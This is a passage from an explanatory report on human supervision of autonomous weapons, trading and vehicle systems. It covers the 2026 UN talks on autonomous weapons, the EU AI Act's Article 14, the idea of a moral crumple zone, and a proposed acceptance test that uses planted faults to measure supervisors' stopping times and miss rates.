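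This is the most useful of the positions for a designer, because it starts from the same facts as an engineering decision. But the exception for defensive weapons is too broad. Patriot was defending against missiles in 2003 when it shot down two friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the presence of friendly forces among the facts a rule should consider, so the exception could also require an airspace without friendly or civilian aircraft, or a reliable way to identify them. It should also require evidence that the person at level four can stop an attack in time, because a person who can't has no more control than at level five.

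Limits set beforehand give people real control over the kinds of harm a machine can do, but they do not show that anyone judged a particular attack. A designer who relies on these limits should say so, and should not also claim that a supervisor with no time to act provides human control.

### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed the question for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

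Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

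Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter report that favours a treaty, describes how the draft became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules.

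A designer therefore has no new treaty to comply with, and the consensus rule makes one unlikely before the experts finish in 2028. States that want to move faster could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the largest military powers might not join. Existing law still applies and requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful.

### How a supervisor can make a bad system look acceptable

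A rule that demands supervision can do harm if the supervision does not work. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued this in 2021 after surveying 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. The algorithms help officials decide matters such as who gets benefits or who stays in jail before trial. Green cited research suggesting that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He concluded that the policies give a false sense of security and legitimise flawed algorithms that governments might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

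Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Even an inattentive supervisor catches an occasional disaster, so weak oversight is better than none if the system would have gone into use anyway, but not if the promise of a supervisor is what gets it approved. Directive 3000.09 comes close to the second case, because human supervision helps some weapons skip senior review. The argument is stronger for machines that act within seconds than for the decisions Green was writing about, which usually take minutes or days.

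The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Police concluded that the safety operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter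 operator complacency.

The operator in this case was partly to blame, so the idea of a moral crumple zone should not automatically excuse operators. But Uber had one person watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly. The Patriot director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 is a clearer case of a moral crumple zone, since the system had responded to an order to get ready by launching.

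Employers can reduce the problem by stating in writing who is responsible for the limits, staffing and alarms, and which faults the supervisor is expected to catch. A supervisor should not be held responsible for a fault that tests show people cannot catch in time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known law on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act excludes purely military systems, and its list of high-risk uses omits automated trading, so most of the systems discussed here fall outside it. It is still a useful comparison because other regulators may copy it.

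The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". That wording is better than requiring only a stop button, because the designer must also consider what the machine does after it is stopped.

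Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping the machine and no share of errors that people must catch. It does call for them to stay aware of automation bias. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that by focusing on the companies that build AI, the law neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Awareness may not help much, since in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, a warning that alarms could fail helped less than experiencing a failure.

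The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

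Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether a company complies. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether there is a stop button and whether staff have had training. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its supervisors miss most errors. An experiment would test whether staff notice faults and intervene correctly while monitoring the system for a set time. This provides real evidence, but it needs expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with experiments used where the checklist leaves doubt.

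A checklist for human-on-the-loop supervision should only decide whether a system is ready for testing. A missing stop button is a good reason to fail the system at once, but confirming that the button exists does not establish whether the supervisor can use it in time.

### An acceptance test

Before the test, the designer and the buyer should agree on the maximum acceptable stopping time, miss rate and rate of false stops. If they set these limits afterwards, they will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieved. They should base the limits on the harm a fault would do, using the same calculation as for the rate cap.

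#### Time the whole stop

A stop drill is timed from when the first sign of a problem appears on the screen, even if nobody has noticed it, until the last machine confirms that it has stopped. The normal staff should carry out the drill over a poor radio link or a slow network, and once with the person in charge out of the room.

Timing each step of a shutdown drill shows where to spend money. Suppose a crew takes 40 seconds to notice a fault, 90 to get permission, 5 to give the order and 25 to receive the last drone's confirmation, for a total of 160 seconds. A faster radio could save at most 25 seconds, while letting the operator stop the drones without asking would save 90 at no cost. The slowest drills matter more than the average, and a drone that never confirms counts as a failure.

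#### Plant faults at peak load

Supervisors should know that the test period includes planted faults, but not when to expect them or what they look like. The faults should appear at the busiest times and near the end of long shifts. Some should set off no alarm, and in others the machine should recommend the wrong action with confidence. If real traffic is too light, the designer can replay the busiest hour on record, or a multiple of it, to check whether the display keeps up.

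Since people catch a larger share of errors when errors are frequent, one planted fault per shift is a reasonable compromise. With three shifts a day, planting 60 faults takes 20 days.

The machine must also be unable to act on a planted fault if the supervisor misses it. Otherwise the test can do real damage, as Knight's leftover test data did in 2011. Weapons tests therefore need a simulator or a launcher without live missiles.

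#### Count misses and false stops

When a test plants faults for a supervisor to catch, a late veto or no response should count as a miss. The test should also count false stops, because a supervisor who stopped everything would catch every planted fault.

Even a perfect score leaves more doubt than one might think. If a supervisor misses 5% of faults, the chance of catching 60 in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 5%. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but a true rate of 4% would still be quite plausible. A handy approximation is that if there are no misses in n faults, the miss rate could be as high as 3/n:

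| Planted faults | Missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Testers are unlikely to plant 3,000 faults at a rate of one per shift. If a single miss could kill many people, this kind of test can identify a bad supervisor, but it can't show that a supervisor is good enough to be the only protection.

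The table also assumes that the faults are independent and resemble real ones. Sixty faults in a single burst are closer to one test than to sixty. If 20 supervisors get three faults each, the result applies to the group as a whole and may hide a weak member, because someone who misses 30% of faults still has a one in three chance of catching all three.

Running the same faults through the automatic controls alone would show whether the supervisor stops any that the controls miss. If the controls stop 55 of the 60 and the supervisor stops 50, all of them among those 55, the supervisor adds no protection against these faults.

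#### Do not rely on the veto rate

Companies may prefer to skip all this and point out that their supervisors rarely need to intervene. But a low veto rate can have very different causes. Suppose three supervisors each watch 10,000 actions and veto ten:

| Supervisor | Wrong actions | Wrong actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
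| Misses most errors of a poor machine | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stops only good actions | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three have a veto rate of 0.1%. The first is excellent, the second lets 90 wrong actions through, and the third blocks only correct actions. A supervisor who is asleep has a rate of zero. To tell them apart, the company has to plant faults or carefully review a random sample of the actions that went ahead.

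#### Practise the restart

A crew that has never restarted the system will hesitate to stop it, so the drill should include the restart. Someone has to find out what the machine left unfinished, such as drones on the ground or a half-completed hedge, and decide whether the cause of the stop is gone. The crew should also check which version of the software it is about to start, since Knight made its fault worse by reverting to an older one. The machine should then run at a low rate under close supervision before it returns to full speed.

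The results should include the time and cost of the restart. If restarting after a false stop takes a day, supervisors will probably wait for proof before stopping the system, so the designer should expect stopping to take longer in a real emergency than in the drill.

The company should repeat the test after any change that could affect the result, such as new software, a larger fleet or fewer staff. If supervisors fail the test, telling them to pay more attention is unlikely to help. The designer should go back to the decision procedure and choose a control that does not depend on supervisors reacting faster, and the company should stop describing the cancel button as a safeguard.
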